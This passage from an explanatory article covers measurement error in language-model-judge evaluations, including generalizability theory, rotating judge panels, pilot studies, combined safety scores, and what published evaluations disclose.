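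For a fixed number of judge calls, the formula also gives the best way to divide them among items, judges and repeated runs. On MT-Bench, Anand found that the best division was 30 items with four judges for 120 calls per system, and 108 items with ten judges for 1,080. A single run was best for every total. Repeating a call reduces only the last term of the formula, while adding an item or judge also reduces other terms. This applies to repeated judging, and measuring how often a model misbehaves on one item still requires repeated responses from the model.

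*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating the judges on a panel instead of having every judge score every response. The first judge scores the first item, the second judge scores the second, and so on. Each judge scores an equal share of the items, so differences in average leniency cancel. In the 400-item example, rotating three judges would give a standard error of 0.020 with 400 calls instead of 1,200. The example ignores the terms that shrink with the total number of calls, so the saving is smaller in practice.

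Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench with five models, which also served as the judges. Each method had the same budget of five judge calls per question, and the table shows how often its top-ranked model differed from the full panel's:

| Use of the five calls | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge scores five responses | 51% |
| A randomly chosen judge scores each of five responses | 33% |
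| Five judges score the same response | 27% |
| Five judges in rotation score one response each | 20% |

Rotation did better than having all five judges score the same response because it sampled more of the evaluated model's behaviour. On MindEval, a test of mental-health support, a single judge produced a different winner from the panel's 20% of the time, while every method that used several judges always produced the same winner as the panel. Rotation therefore helps most when models' scores are close or their responses vary a lot.

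### A single coefficient for overall safety

Generalizability theory can also treat whole benchmarks as the items. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported that any overall safety score built from the study's benchmarks would have a generalizability coefficient of 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.752. The choice of benchmark explained 19.3% of the variance in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.4%.

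The coefficient measures whether the benchmarks agree about which models are safer, so it can be zero even when every individual score is perfectly repeatable. Suppose model A always scores 90% on a bias test and 50% on a sycophancy test, while model B always scores 50% and 90%. Both average 70%, so the average doesn't distinguish them.

The interval is too wide to support Gringras's conclusion that separate reporting is "a mathematical necessity", at least for these benchmarks. Six models and four benchmarks provide little information about how far models differ overall, and a true coefficient of 0.752 would make a combined score fairly useful. Messing points out that estimates of exactly zero are common in this kind of analysis when a component is small. The stronger argument for separate scores is that the models' order reversed from one benchmark to another, which an average would hide.

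### From a pilot to a full evaluation

An evaluator should first decide what the score measures, including the answer format, the conditions of use, and whether the result will be used to rank models or to test one against a pass mark. Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test may measure different things, so the evaluator should report their scores separately. Scores from different wordings of the same request, in the same format, are more suitable for averaging.

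The next step is a small crossed pilot. For a pipeline with one judge, Messing suggests at least 30 items, three prompt wordings and five runs, or 450 calls, plus a second judge on some items to measure disagreement. In a test on ratings of political ideology, a pilot of 4,050 calls found the same largest variance components as the full 54,000. It predicted the error variance to within 6% for one scoring method but underestimated it by 25.5% for the other. The pilot was a subset of the full data, so an independent pilot might do worse.

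A small safety pilot may also contain no unsafe responses when they are rare. If 6% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 30 has a 16% chance of containing none. The evaluator can add borderline responses, but must then reweight the variance components before using them to predict the error of a normal test.

A pilot can also fail without any visible error. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges initially returned a stored copy of the earlier reply for 99.8% of repeated calls. This made the judges look perfectly consistent, and only the reply identifiers revealed the fault. Some reasoning models returned empty replies because the token limit left no room for a score after the reasoning.

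With the components in hand, the evaluator can divide each by the planned number of items, judges, prompts and runs, and spend on whichever result is largest:

| Largest term after division | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Model by item | More items |
| Model by judge | More judges, or judges in rotation |
| Model by prompt | An average over several wordings |
| Variation between identical runs | More items first, then more runs |

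Adding judges helps only if they differ from one another. Anand found that the same model accessed through two providers disagreed with itself at most 5% as much as distinct models disagreed with each other. Among five open-weight judges, models from different families disagreed about twice as much as models from the same family. A panel made up of several versions of one company's model is therefore less independent than its size suggests.

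The evaluator should then fix the version of every model and program, and store each prompt, response and judge reply in full. Stored responses let the evaluator add a judge later without rerunning the evaluated models. When a provider withdraws a judge, the evaluator can have the old and new judges score the same responses before the switch. The evaluator must still use the same judge to compare old and new models, as the changes to the Perspective API showed.

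Finally, the report should give the average score, a standard error that includes all the measured components, and the lowest and highest scores across configurations. The evaluator should choose the configurations before seeing the results. In the simulation based on Messing's safety data, a developer who tried several configurations and published only the best score would gain about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a similar simulation based on the ideology ratings, averaging over three judges and five wordings reduced the gain by 46%.

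### Errors that remain after averaging

Averaging scores, like taking a majority vote, doesn't remove an error that all the judges share. In their model, Zhu and colleagues treat the panel's average as the correct score, so their method can't detect such an error.

Anand shows that reliability can improve much more than accuracy, using a set of summaries that human experts had also rated. Going from ten items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised the reliability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959, but raised the rank correlation with the experts (Kendall's tau) only from 0.596 to 0.710. Even the largest panel was not much better than chance at identifying the experts' top three systems.

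Disagreement between judges helps find some errors. Messing compared judges with nine human raters on 50 responses about state institutions. The judges always matched the human majority on the third of responses where verdicts varied least between configurations, and 55% of the time on the third where verdicts varied most. Sending the responses with the most varied verdicts to human reviewers is a good use of their time, but reviewers also need a random sample of the rest, because a mistake that every judge makes produces no disagreement.

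An average can also be meaningless when judges give incompatible answers. In Messing's ideology test, three judges compared pairs of responses. One judge chose the first response in 5–15% of pairs, depending on the configuration, another in 22–34% and the third in 55–71%. The overall average of 34% described none of them well. The judges had been choosing the second response too often, even after Messing balanced the order, and fixing that requires repairing the scoring method.

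These calculations also don't account for hazards that the test leaves out. A toxicity test with no coded hate speech can have a tiny standard error and still miss a serious weakness in the model.

### What evaluators disclose

Few published evaluations contain enough information for this kind of analysis. Anand examined 227 papers from 2024 to 2026 that used a language-model judge to compare systems:

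| Information | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge | 91% |
| Number of items | 70% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 46% |
| Version of the judge | 39% |
| Whether the researchers repeated the evaluation | 20% |
| Control of the order of responses | 16% |

A language model extracted these figures. A human checked 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed closely about repetition, but the human was more lenient about what counts as stating a version, so the 39% is less certain.

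Public leaderboards can also leave out uncertainty that the benchmark's designers planned for. According to Messing, AILuminate's technical paper explains how to calculate upper and lower bounds from its scorers' error rates, but the leaderboard shows only grades from "Poor" to "Excellent".

Developers' own reports appear to have similar gaps. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, written in early 2026, Gringras said that no major model card he had reviewed stated whether its safety benchmarks used multiple-choice or open-ended answers. He didn't name the cards, and developers have released many models since, so this is weak evidence about current practice. Developers could report the format in one line, and Li and colleagues offer a template for disclosing the other settings.

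NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, was open for public comment until 31 March 2026. Gringras argued that it should ask evaluators to report scores in both formats. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. According to Messing, its method divides the variance into variance between questions and variance within each question, with no separate terms for the prompt or the judge.
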